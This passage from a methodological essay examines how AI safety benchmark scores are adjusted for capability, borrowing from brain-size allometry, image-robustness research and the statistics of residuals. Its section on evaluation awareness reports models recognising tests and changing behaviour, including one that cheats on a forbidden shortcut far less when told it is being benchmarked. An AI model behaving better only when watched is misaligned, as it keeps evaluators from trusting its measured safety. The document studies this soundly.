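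Differences near 0% or 100% look larger on this scale. In *XL-SafetyBench*, the ten-language benchmark, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap of 3.1 points. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 were almost as far apart, at 50.0% and 47.1%. But the odds of a successful attack were more than twice as high for Opus as for Sonnet, and only 12% higher for Gemini 3 Flash than for GPT-5.4. Anyone worried about rare failures would care more about the difference between Opus and Sonnet.

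Logits are infinite at exactly 0 and 100%, and results do reach these limits. For example, all the Japanese attack prompts succeeded against Mistral Large 3. Logistic regression avoids the problem by using the counts of safe and unsafe responses instead of transforming each percentage.

The relation can bend for a different reason at the low end of the capability range, where a model may fail to give harmful help simply because it can't follow the request. XL-SafetyBench also covers 27 models built for particular countries, and it counts irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Only 8% of attacks succeeded against CroissantLLM, a French model with 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4 on the French prompts. But 63% of CroissantLLM's replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Seven of the country-specific models had attack success rates below 35%, and four of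 those gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals.

Safety scores may therefore start high among the weakest models, fall as models become able to comply, and rise again where developers invest in safety training. Neither a straight line nor a logit curve can fit that shape. It would be better to exclude from the reference group any models that can't carry out the requests, or at least to stop counting their confusion as safety.

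### Slopes within and between groups

A single dataset can contain two different slopes. Baker and colleagues had measurements of individual animals for 376 vertebrate species, with at least ten animals for each. They split each animal's body size (in logarithms) into the average for its species and its own distance from that average, and estimated a slope for each part:

log(brain) = a + b_between × (species average) + b_within × (distance from species average)

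This technique is called within-group centring. The slope was 0.59 between species and 0.41 within them. A species twice as heavy as another has a brain about 51% larger on average, but an individual twice as heavy as another of its own species has a brain only about 33% larger.

The within-species slopes also explain the curve between species. They are flatter in larger species, and the curve disappeared once the analysis allowed for this. No one yet knows why the slopes flatten. Venditti and colleagues had tested whether the energy demand of brain tissue causes the curve in mammals, but the curve remained after they accounted for it.

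Using one slope in place of the other leads to mistakes. The slope across species is a poor guide to what would happen to one species if it grew larger, and the slope across AI models is also a poor guide to what happens when a developer makes one of its own models more capable.

XL-SafetyBench shows how much the two can differ. Centring of this kind produced the change described earlier, where the correlation between exam accuracy and attack success weakened from −0.47 to −0.03. The benchmark's other measure, how often a model notices a local taboo buried in an ordinary request, kept somewhat more of its correlation with accuracy, which fell from 0.84 to 0.23.

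Most of the original −0.47 must come from differences between models, because the average attack success rate ranges from 3% to 99% across models but only from 35% to 57% across languages. The part due to languages depends largely on English. Across the ten language averages, the correlation between accuracy and attack success is about −0.43, but without English it is only −0.05.

### Related models are not independent

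Treating the 100 combinations of model and language in the same data as independent would overcount the evidence, because they come from only ten models and each model behaves fairly similarly across languages. With 100 independent points, a correlation of −0.47 would have a 95% interval of about −0.61 to −0.30. With ten, the interval would be about −0.85 to +0.23, which includes zero.

Biologists have the same problem with related species. Chimpanzees and bonobos have similar brains largely because they inherited them from a recent common ancestor, so the second species adds little new information. Ordinary regression treats them as two independent cases, which makes the estimated slope look more certain than it is and lets a group with many species pull the fitted line towards itself.

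Phylogenetic regression corrects for this by using a family tree with dated branches. It assumes that the residuals of two species are more alike the longer their ancestors shared a branch, and it gives less weight to species with many close relatives. An older method does much the same by comparing the branches at each fork in the tree, which turns N species into N − 1 independent contrasts. As Warton and colleagues explain, researchers then fit differences in brain size to differences in body size, forcing the line through zero because zero means no divergence in either trait.

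AI models from one developer are related in much the same way. They often share training data, safety policies and even weights. Suppose a baseline uses 30 models, five from each of six developers, and residuals within a developer have a correlation of 0.8. For estimating the average residual, n models with k per developer are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

independent models. Here that is 30 / 4.2, or about seven.

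Kinship can also affect the test itself. XL-SafetyBench uses attack prompts that had succeeded against GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer OpenAI and Google models may share some of those models' weaknesses, which would make them look less safe than models from other companies. XL-SafetyBench acknowledges that this selection may affect models unequally.

A full phylogenetic regression would be hard for AI. Developers seldom publish a complete record of which models were derived from which, and the history isn't a simple tree, because one company may train a model on the outputs of another company's model. A simpler approach is to treat each developer as a family and check whether the results still hold. The 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* includes this kind of check for its capability-adjusted correlations. Removing each developer's average goes further, but it also removes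 the differences between developers, which may be what a buyer wants to know. To keep those differences, one can estimate the slope within developers and then use it to compare models from different developers.

### A line joining models with the same safety work

A group of primatologists has proposed a similar baseline for brain size. It is based on how much more brain a larger animal needs to be as clever as a smaller one, rather than on the typical brain size for a given body size. They call this rate the slope of cognitive equivalence.

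One estimate of the slope relating brain size to body size comes from primate species in which males are much heavier than females. The sexes of a species share the same body plan, and the method assumes that they are cognitively equal, so a line through the female and male averages should show how much extra brain a larger body needs. Earlier estimates from individual animals were too flat because of errors in the individual measurements. Averages from large samples avoid most of this problem. The resulting slope was about 0.27.

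van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, put the brain needed to run the body at 0.065 × body^0.27, with body mass in grams, and regard the rest as available for cognition. (They also found that EQ did not predict short-term memory across 41 primate species.)

The choice of slope has a large effect on EQ. With the slope of 0.27, a male twice as heavy as a female has a brain about 21% heavier. But a baseline with exponent 2/3 predicts a brain 59% heavier, so his EQ is about a quarter lower than hers, even though the two are supposed to be equally clever.

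The AI counterpart would be a line joining models that had received the same safety work but differed in capability. Suppose a company trains a small and a large model with the same safety data and methods. The small model has a capability index of 0 and a safety score of 45, and the large one has an index of 1.5 and a score of 51. The usual baseline of 40 + 10 × index gives them adjusted scores of +5 and −4, so the same safety work looks good in one model and poor in the other. The line through the two models has a slope of 4, and a baseline with that slope would give them equal adjusted scores.

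The usual baseline is steeper in this example because the companies with the most capable models also do more safety work. Its slope combines the effect of capability with the effect of that extra work. Companies at the frontier then get credit only for safety work beyond what their frontier rivals do. That may suit a buyer who wants to know which model is unusual for its class, but it is a poor measure of how much safety work a company has done.

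No one seems to have properly measured the slope of safety score against capability among models given equal safety work. XL-SafetyBench includes three pairs of models, each pair from a single company. The attack success rate is 12.1 points lower for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5-mini, and 6.6 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 3 Flash, but 3.1 points higher for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These comparisons aren't clean, because the models in each pair belong to different releases and may have had different safety training.

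A developer could do much better by training models of several sizes on identical safety data and publishing their scores. It would still have to decide what counts as the same safety work. A larger model may learn more from the same examples, in which case the extra safety is part of the effect of capability and belongs in the slope. A larger model might also need different examples, because it can do harmful things that a smaller one can't. The same safety work would then be hard to define, much as it is hard to be sure that two animals are equally clever.

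### Refitted and frozen baselines

A baseline fitted by least squares has another property that matters when models improve over time. Its intercept is

a = average y − b × average x

and it follows that the residuals in the reference group always add up to zero. Suppose every developer makes its models 8 points safer at each level of capability. If one refits the baseline to the new models, it rises by 8 points and their average adjusted score is zero, just as before. The adjusted scores can still show who is ahead of whom, but they can't show that everyone has improved.

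Fitting a single baseline to old and new models together only partly solves the problem. In an invented example, three old models lie exactly on the line 40 + 10 × index. Three new models are more capable and score 8 points above that line. A least-squares line through all six is 41.6 + 12.4 × index.

| Model | Capability index | Safety score | Adjusted score, all six models | Adjusted score, old baseline |
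|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | −1 | 30 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 40 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 1 | 50 | −4.0 | 0 |
| New 1 | 1 | 58 | +4.0 | +8 |
| New 2 | 2 | 68 | +1.6 | +8 |
| New 3 | 3 | 78 | −0.8 | +8 |

The joint baseline shows an average improvement of only 3.2 points. The new models are also more capable than the old ones, so including them makes the slope steeper, and the regression attributes much of their progress to capability. The most capable model even gets a negative adjusted score, though it is 8 points safer than the line fitted to the old models predicts.

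A frozen baseline avoids this. Researchers fit it once, publish the coefficients and the list of reference models, and score later models against the same line. Jerison's formula works this way, since the expected brain mass of a 70-kilogram mammal doesn't change when someone measures more mammals. The capability index must also stay frozen, along with its benchmarks, weights, averages and standard deviations. If researchers restandardise the index on each new generation of models, an index of 1 means a higher level of capability each time.

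The drawback is that new models soon exceed the capability range of the old ones. The two most capable models in the table have indices of 2 and 3, but the old baseline has no data above 1. Their scores of +8 depend on the line staying straight beyond that point, and the sperm whale example shows how badly such an extrapolation can fail. The comparison at an index of 1 is safer because both generations have a model there. The new one scores 8 points higher. When a baseline becomes too old to use, whoever maintains it can score the same set of models against both the old baseline and its replacement, so readers can convert between them.

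Even on a frozen baseline, a rising average may come from only a few developers. Venditti and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the old idea that mammals' brains have generally grown relative to their bodies over evolutionary time. The trend was significant for mammals as a whole, but when they let it differ between orders, it was significant only in rodents, carnivores and primates.

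## Choosing and measuring the capability variable

Capability can't be measured directly the way body mass can, so anyone who fits a capability baseline has to choose a measurable proxy. That choice can determine which models fall above the baseline. Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same problem some years ago, and their work is the closest precedent in machine learning.

### Effective robustness

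An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers usually train and test classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy tends to drop on photographs collected in a different way, and a classifier that loses little accuracy is called robust.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set modelled on the original, almost perfectly. A method that seemed to make classifiers more robust had therefore often just made them more accurate. To separate the two, they defined effective robustness as a residual:

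effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − expected accuracy

expected accuracy = expit(w × logit(standard accuracy) + c)

Here expit turns a logit back into a proportion, and w and c are the slope and intercept of a straight line fitted on the logit scale. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted images and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If w = 1 and c = −0.5, the baseline predicts 70.8% for the first classifier and 84.5% for the second. Their effective robustness is then +4.2 and −8.5 points, even though the second classifier is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

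The baseline was fitted only to the 78 standard classifiers, whose developers had taken no special steps to improve robustness. A score of zero therefore means that a model is no more robust than an ordinary classifier of the same accuracy. It's hard to fit a baseline for safety scores the same way, because almost every chat model has had some safety training.

The image baseline also has experimental support. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Taori and colleagues showed that training on a random subset of the same data changes a classifier's accuracy but not its effective robustness, so the classifier stays on the baseline. No one has yet run a similar experiment on safety scores.

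Effective robustness has an obvious loophole, which is that a method can raise it by making the classifier worse. Taori and colleagues therefore paired it with a second measure:

relative robustness = shifted accuracy with the method − shifted accuracy without it

Effective and relative robustness can differ greatly. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand small changes designed to fool it. On a test using neighbouring video frames, classifiers with this training had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, meaning they did well for classifiers of such low accuracy. But among those built on one common network design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning they were wrong more often than the same network without the training.

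A safety method could do the same thing. Under the earlier invented baseline of 40 + 10 × capability index, a model with an index of 1.5 and a safety score of 55 is exactly on the line, so its adjusted score is 0. If a new training step lowers its index to 0.5 and its safety score to 50, the adjusted score rises to +5, although the model has become less safe. Only a comparison with the model from before the step would reveal this, and usually only the developer has that version.

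### Two baseline tests and two winners

Effective robustness worked well as long as everyone trained on ImageNet. CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with captions, then seemed far more robust than ordinary classifiers. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) checked whether the choice of baseline test had produced this result.

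They compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, on a shifted test, ImageNetV2. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. When they plotted it against accuracy on a YFCC test, the ImageNet models looked more robust, although each model's ImageNetV2 accuracy was unchanged.

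A model does relatively badly on a test unlike its training data. That low score leads to a low expected accuracy on the shifted images, and the model's actual accuracy is then higher than expected.

Shi and colleagues' remedy was to use both tests at once, which turns the baseline from a line into a plane:

expected accuracy = expit(w₁ × logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test 2) + c)

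One comparison used CIFAR-10.2, a set of small images in ten categories, as the shifted test. With accuracy on the related CIFAR-10 test as the only covariate, 89 models trained on ImageNet scored an average of 3.91 points higher than expected. Adding an ImageNet test to the baseline reduced this advantage to 0.56 points. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, the average advantage across four shifted tests fell from 5.96 points to zero.

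The plane fits much better than the single line, but adjusting for both accuracies may also remove real differences in robustness. A model that does well on the ImageNet test and badly on the YFCC test was almost certainly trained on ImageNet, so the two accuracies together nearly reveal the training data. If one dataset produced more robust models, the regression could attribute some of that benefit to the pattern of test scores. Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the datasets and tested the plane on models left out of the fit, which it generally predicted better than the single line did. This supports using the plane for prediction but doesn't settle whether the training data cause a difference in robustness.

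Language models have the first of these problems too. If a developer neglects the skills that a capability index tests, its models score low on the index. On any safety benchmark where scores rise with capability, their expected scores are then too low, which makes their adjusted scores too high. Shi and colleagues' remedy requires knowing what data every model was trained on, so, as they point out, it can't be used for models with private training data.

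### Compute, components and fixed averages

One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unlike a benchmark score, it does not depend on which questions a tester picks, and a developer can't inflate it by training the model for a particular test. But companies often keep the figure private, and it leaves out improvements in method.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold per year, though its estimates for three model families range from no reduction to fiftyfold. Equivalently, capability at fixed compute rose by about 0.3 units a year on the paper's scale, a third of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. A baseline that predicts safety scores from compute ignores this rise, so newer models would get better adjusted scores on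 every safety benchmark where scores rise with capability, even with the same safety work.

The first principal component, which Ren and colleagues used for their capability index, does respond to better methods because it comes from the scores themselves, but its meaning depends on which models are in the table. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant component of results from a public leaderboard was largely a proxy for the number of parameters. If a table includes both tiny and huge models, adjusting for the component may do little more than adjust for size. Calculating the component also requires every model's score on every benchmark, or a way to estimate the missing ones.

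The simplest option is a fixed average of two or three well-known exams, such as MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions on many subjects, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Anyone can reproduce it, and it doesn't change when someone adds a model. But an average of so few exams is noisy. Ho and colleagues tested how well different measures predicted a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 50% success. Scores on the hardest part of GPQA explained 75% of the variance in log time horizon, compared with 85% for their combined index. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Time horizon mostly reflects software tasks, so this is only one check on general capability, but it suggests how much one exam can miss.

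Fixed averages also wear out as models approach full marks, and combined indices are an attempt to get round this.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known combined index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

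C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, also called expit. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%.

None of these quantities can be observed directly, so the method estimates them by finding the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks with only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

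On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives expected scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5, using Ho and colleagues' capability values of 1.77 and 2.65. If the difficulty were 0, the expected scores would be 99.5% and 99.96%, or about five errors and fewer than one on 1,000 questions. A few mistakes in the answer key would hide that difference.

A saturated benchmark like this is especially harmful when used to set a baseline. If the capability measure gives GPT-4o and GPT-5 nearly the same score, their expected safety scores will also be nearly the same, and GPT-5's adjusted score will include any safety gain that comes with capability. Epoch AI guards against saturation in its separate indices for skills such as mathematics by requiring scores between 5% and 95% on at least two relevant benchmarks. A fixed average used for safety adjustment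 could adopt the same rule.

Using ECI as a covariate requires care for two reasons. First, a model's index can shift when Epoch AI adds other models and benchmarks, so one should record the version used. Second, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning allowed. If a safety benchmark runs the same model with little reasoning, the expected safety score is based on a stronger configuration than the one tested for safety.

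### Shifting and stretching the scale

The zero point and unit of the ECI scale are arbitrary. Expected scores depend only on α × (C − D), so they stay the same if every capability and difficulty increases by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

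Shifting and rescaling the capability index linearly doesn't change the residuals from a straight-line baseline. Suppose the baseline is 40 + 10 × index, and a new index equals 100 + 10 × the old one. The refitted baseline is −60 + 1 × new index. A model at 1.5 on the old index is at 115 on the new one, and both baselines predict 55. The slope does change, from 10 to 1, so slopes from different indices can't be compared directly.

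Stretching part of the scale keeps models in the same order but can greatly change their relative spacing. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon, apparently in minutes, is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the model's score on the index. Either C or the time horizon could serve as the capability variable. OpenAI's o1 scores 2.28 on the index, 58% of the way from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The formula gives GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 time horizons of about 7, 46 and 181 minutes, which puts o1 only 23% of the way.

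Suppose GPT-4o has a safety score of 60, GPT-5 has 80, o1 has 68, and the baseline runs through the first two. (The safety scores are invented.)

| Capability variable | Expected score for o1 | Adjusted score for o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 71.6 | −3.6 |
| Time horizon in minutes | 64.5 | +3.5 |

Whether o1 counts as unusually safe depends entirely on how far apart the capability scale places the models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no single spacing is correct. The intervals in ECI come from assuming that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, but other S-shaped curves can fit the data just as well. Without that assumption, the data support little more than a ranking of the models.

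Adjustment can still be useful. Lewis finds that ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a model's rank on it, so moderate changes to the shape of the scale would not alter the broad pattern. Rank correlations don't change when the scale is stretched, which is a good reason for Ren and colleagues to use them. A practical test for adjusted scores is to refit the baseline with a plausible alternative scale, or with a curve, and see whether the model's adjusted score changes sign. If it does, the score reflects a convention about units.

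### Claudiness

A single capability score can also leave out a dimension along which models differ. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind ECI. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on every listed benchmark, as one would expect of general capability. The second, which was only borderline significant, had positive weights on computer-use and agentic tasks and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics.

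The five models with the highest values on the second component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham called this component "Claudiness".

Two models with the same general capability can therefore differ in the skill that a particular safety test calls for. Suppose a benchmark asks agents to carry out harmful tasks on a computer, and a model that is good at operating computers completes more of them. In an invented example, the safety score is

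50 + 5 × general capability − 3 × Claudiness

and two models both have a general capability of 1. One has a Claudiness of +1.5 and scores 50.5. The other has −1.5 and scores 59.5. A baseline on general capability predicts 55 for both, so their adjusted scores are −4.5 and +4.5. The 9-point gap comes from agent skills that the single index leaves out.

Adding the second component to the baseline would remove the gap, but it has the same drawback as Shi and colleagues' plane. Claudiness nearly identifies the developer. If Anthropic's models behave differently because of their safety training, a regression that includes Claudiness may attribute that difference to skills and remove it from the adjusted scores. A capability measure that matches the test, such as success on harmless tasks with the same tools, is safer because it measures the relevant skill without identifying the developer.

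Analyses differ in how many dimensions they find. The *ADELE technical blog* lists one with three factors, another with a single factor, and Burnham's with two, and attributes the difference partly to the changing set of models. Burnham describes two possible reasons why one dimension dominates. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be paying to improve many separate abilities at the same time. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second. If the second explanation is right, equal general capability only means an equal average over the skills that developers currently train, which is weak evidence that two models are equally able to do the tasks in a safety test.

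### What measurement error leaves behind

Even a capability index with the right dimension and the right spacing contains noise, and a noisy covariate removes only part of what it measures. The algebra is short. Let C be true capability, measured from the average, and let X = C + e be the index, where e is random error. Let the safety score be

S = a + bC + u

where u is everything about safety that is unrelated to capability. The reliability of the index, L, is the share of its variance that comes from true capability:

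L = variance of C / variance of X

The error e has nothing to do with safety, so it dilutes the relation, and the fitted slope is Lb instead of b. Subtracting the baseline gives the adjusted score:

S − a − LbX = (1 − L)bC + u − Lbe

Only u belongs there. The first term is leftover capability, and the last penalises any model whose capability the index happens to overestimate.

With b = 0.8 and L = 0.8, the fitted slope is 0.64, and the adjusted score still rises by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for each unit of true capability. A model 2 units above average in true capability therefore gets an undeserved bonus of 0.32. If C and S both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between adjusted score and true capability is about 0.23. Least squares always makes the correlation between adjusted score and the index exactly zero, so checking it can't reveal the problem.

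Adjusting for a confounder that is measured with error can leave some of its effect in place, a problem epidemiologists call residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. In their simulated data for 120 days, the correlation between the two is 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33. Repeating the simulation 10,000 times gave a spurious link in 92% of cases.

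A larger sample makes the false finding more likely, because it gives the test more power to detect the leftover association. In one of their scenarios, with 3,000 observations, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false positive 16% of the time when reliability is 0.8 and 48% of the time when it is 0.4.

Measurement error in the capability index can also make two safety benchmarks look related when they share only capability. Suppose two such benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with true capability. After adjustment for an index with a reliability of 0.8, they still have a partial correlation of 0.26, which someone could easily mistake for a general "safety factor". This correlation usually wouldn't be statistically significant with 26 models, but it usually would be with 120.

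*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95 between ECI and an index built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. If the two indices have independent errors of similar size, this correlation estimates their reliability, L, and with b = 0.8 only 0.04 of capability would remain in the adjusted score.

That is probably too optimistic for comparisons among current leading models, which are the ones people care about most. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations, since almost any test can separate a 2019 model from a 2025 one. Current leading models differ less in true capability, but the errors needn't be smaller. If the standard deviation of true capability is a third as large and the error is unchanged, L falls from 0.95 to about 0.68, and the leftover rises from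 0.04 to 0.26.

Some errors are systematic. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index would overstate these models' capability. Where safety rises with capability, their expected safety scores would then be too high, and the models would look less safe than they are.

Dividing the fitted slope by an estimate of L corrects for random error. In the example, 0.64 / 0.8 recovers the true slope of 0.8. The uncorrected line is still the right one for predicting a safety score from the index, and it fails only when someone treats the residual as free of capability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the covariate as an unobserved quantity with noisy indicators. Since nobody knows L precisely, it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several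 values, say 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and check whether the ranking holds.

### When capable models recognise the test

Safety scores contain error too. If the error is random, it makes the adjusted scores less precise without favouring capable models. But the error may depend on capability, because some models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

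Suppose recognition changes the measured safety score by g points, on average, for each unit of capability, and let h be the amount by which one model's change differs from that average. The measured score is then

S = a + (b + g)C + u + h

The fitted slope is b + g, so it no longer measures how real safety changes with capability. The baseline absorbs g, so adjusted scores exclude it, but they keep all of h, so a model that behaves unusually well under test for its capability is scored as unusually safe.

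The evidence that recognition grows with capability is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that a test signal in the internal activity of 15 models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, grew stronger with size. The trend excludes the Qwen models, which did not fit it. The analysis also used the best layer of each model, and larger models have more layers to choose from, which could explain a little of the rise.

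Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relation in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They asked 37 open models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tenfold increase in model size added only about 0.07 to the score. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. When they separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, the best score was 0.622. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognize tests therefore came from recognizing exam-style formatting.

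If training matters more than size, h could be large, and changes between releases suggest that h can be large. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for its predecessor, according to 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

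A model may often recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often recognition occurs but not how much it affects behaviour. By Anthropic's measure, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became safer, or by how much.

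In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect in a small experiment. Two successive Anthropic models attempted a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the models was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. The experiment used a single task and peralice calls the work very tentative, but no plausible difference in general capability between two such close releases would predict that the line doubles the gap.

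Nayan and colleagues' results don't support the assumption that recognition always makes models look safer. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests averaged 18.0% normally and 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found an error in the opposite direction. They compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests for agents with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test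 had the largest gaps between test and real use.

So g could be positive or negative, and neither an awareness rate nor a capability index is enough to correct for it. The most direct correction is to compare each model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real tasks. A developer can do this with its own usage records, but outside evaluators can usually see only how the model behaves in tests.

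## Using residuals as data: biased comparisons and missing error bars

An adjusted safety score is a residual from a regression, and a second analysis that ignores that regression can give the wrong estimates and the wrong error bars. This can happen when someone treats the scores as measurements and averages them by developer, correlates them with spending on safety research or ranks the models by them. Ecologists treated their own residuals this way for years.

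### The two-step habit in ecology

Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether the animals at one site are better fed than those at another. Longer animals weigh more, so the comparison has to account for length. Ecologists commonly did this by regressing body mass on body length across all the animals, saving the residuals, and then testing whether the average residual differed between the sites. García-Berthou (2001), in *On the misuse of residuals in ecology*, found this procedure in 8% of the papers that the *Journal of Animal Ecology* published in 1999 and in 2% of those in *Ecology*.

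García-Berthou objects mainly that the procedure is improvised and has no statistical justification. The first step ignores the sites when it estimates the slope, so its slope differs from that of a regression that includes them. The second step treats that slope as a known constant, which overstates how much information is left for the test. The procedure also assumes that the regression lines for the two sites are parallel. García-Berthou advises ecologists to use a joint regression on size and group instead.

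*On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology* (Freckleton, 2002) extended the criticism to cases where the second predictor is a continuous variable instead of a group. If that predictor is correlated with size, the two-step estimate of its effect is biased. Ecological predictors are usually correlated, and so are the properties of AI models that people want to understand.

### Deriving the bias

Let S be the safety score, C capability and D the second predictor, such as which developer made the model. The true relation is

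S = a + bC + dD + u

where u is unrelated to C and D. We want to know d, the effect of D at equal capability.

The first step regresses S on C alone. If C and D are correlated, C partly predicts D, and the fitted line credits capability with that part of D's effect. Write D̃ for the rest of D, meaning the residual from regressing D on C. The adjusted safety score is then

S̃ = dD̃ + u

The second step regresses S̃ on the whole of D. A regression slope is a covariance divided by a variance, and the covariance of D̃ with D is just the variance of D̃, so

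two-step slope = d × variance of D̃ / variance of D = d(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between C and D. The estimate shrinks towards zero whatever the sign of r. It loses 9% of the effect if r is 0.3, 36% if r is 0.6 and 81% if r is 0.9.

Here is an AI example with invented numbers. Half the models in a panel come from developer A and half from developer B. Capability has a standard deviation of 1, and B's models are 1.2 units more capable on average, which makes the correlation between developer and capability 0.6. Within each developer, safety rises by 0.5 per unit of capability. At equal capability, B's models are 0.4 units safer. The average safety gap is then

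0.5 × 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.0

A line fitted to all the models has a slope of 0.62 rather than the correct 0.5, because B's models are both more capable and safer for their capability. With the fitted slope, capability accounts for 0.62 × 1.2 = 0.744 of the gap, so the average adjusted scores differ by only 0.256, which is 0.4 × (1 − 0.36). With the correct slope, capability would account for 0.6 of the gap, leaving the true difference of 0.4.

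The error comes from fitting the baseline to the same models being compared. A frozen baseline fitted to other models would give 0.4 if its slope were correct, but the slope would still be uncertain, and a test on the residuals ignores that uncertainty. *Anova of Residuals and Ancova* (Maxwell, Delaney and Manheimer, 1985) showed that residuals from the whole-sample slope make the significance test too conservative, while residuals from the average within-group slope produce too many false positives.

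Adding a second predictor to the second step can even create a spurious effect. Suppose two training practices are uncorrelated with each other but each correlates at 0.6 with capability. The first raises safety by 0.4 per standard deviation and the second has no effect. Regressing the adjusted scores on both gives 0.256 for the first practice and −0.144 for the second, so the second looks harmful. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, found that this two-step method was common in accounting research and could produce both false positives and false negatives.

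### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

The simplest repair is to fit S on C and D together. Another is to remove capability from both variables. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem guarantees that the two methods give the same answer:

coefficient of D when S is regressed on C and D = slope when S̃ is regressed on D̃

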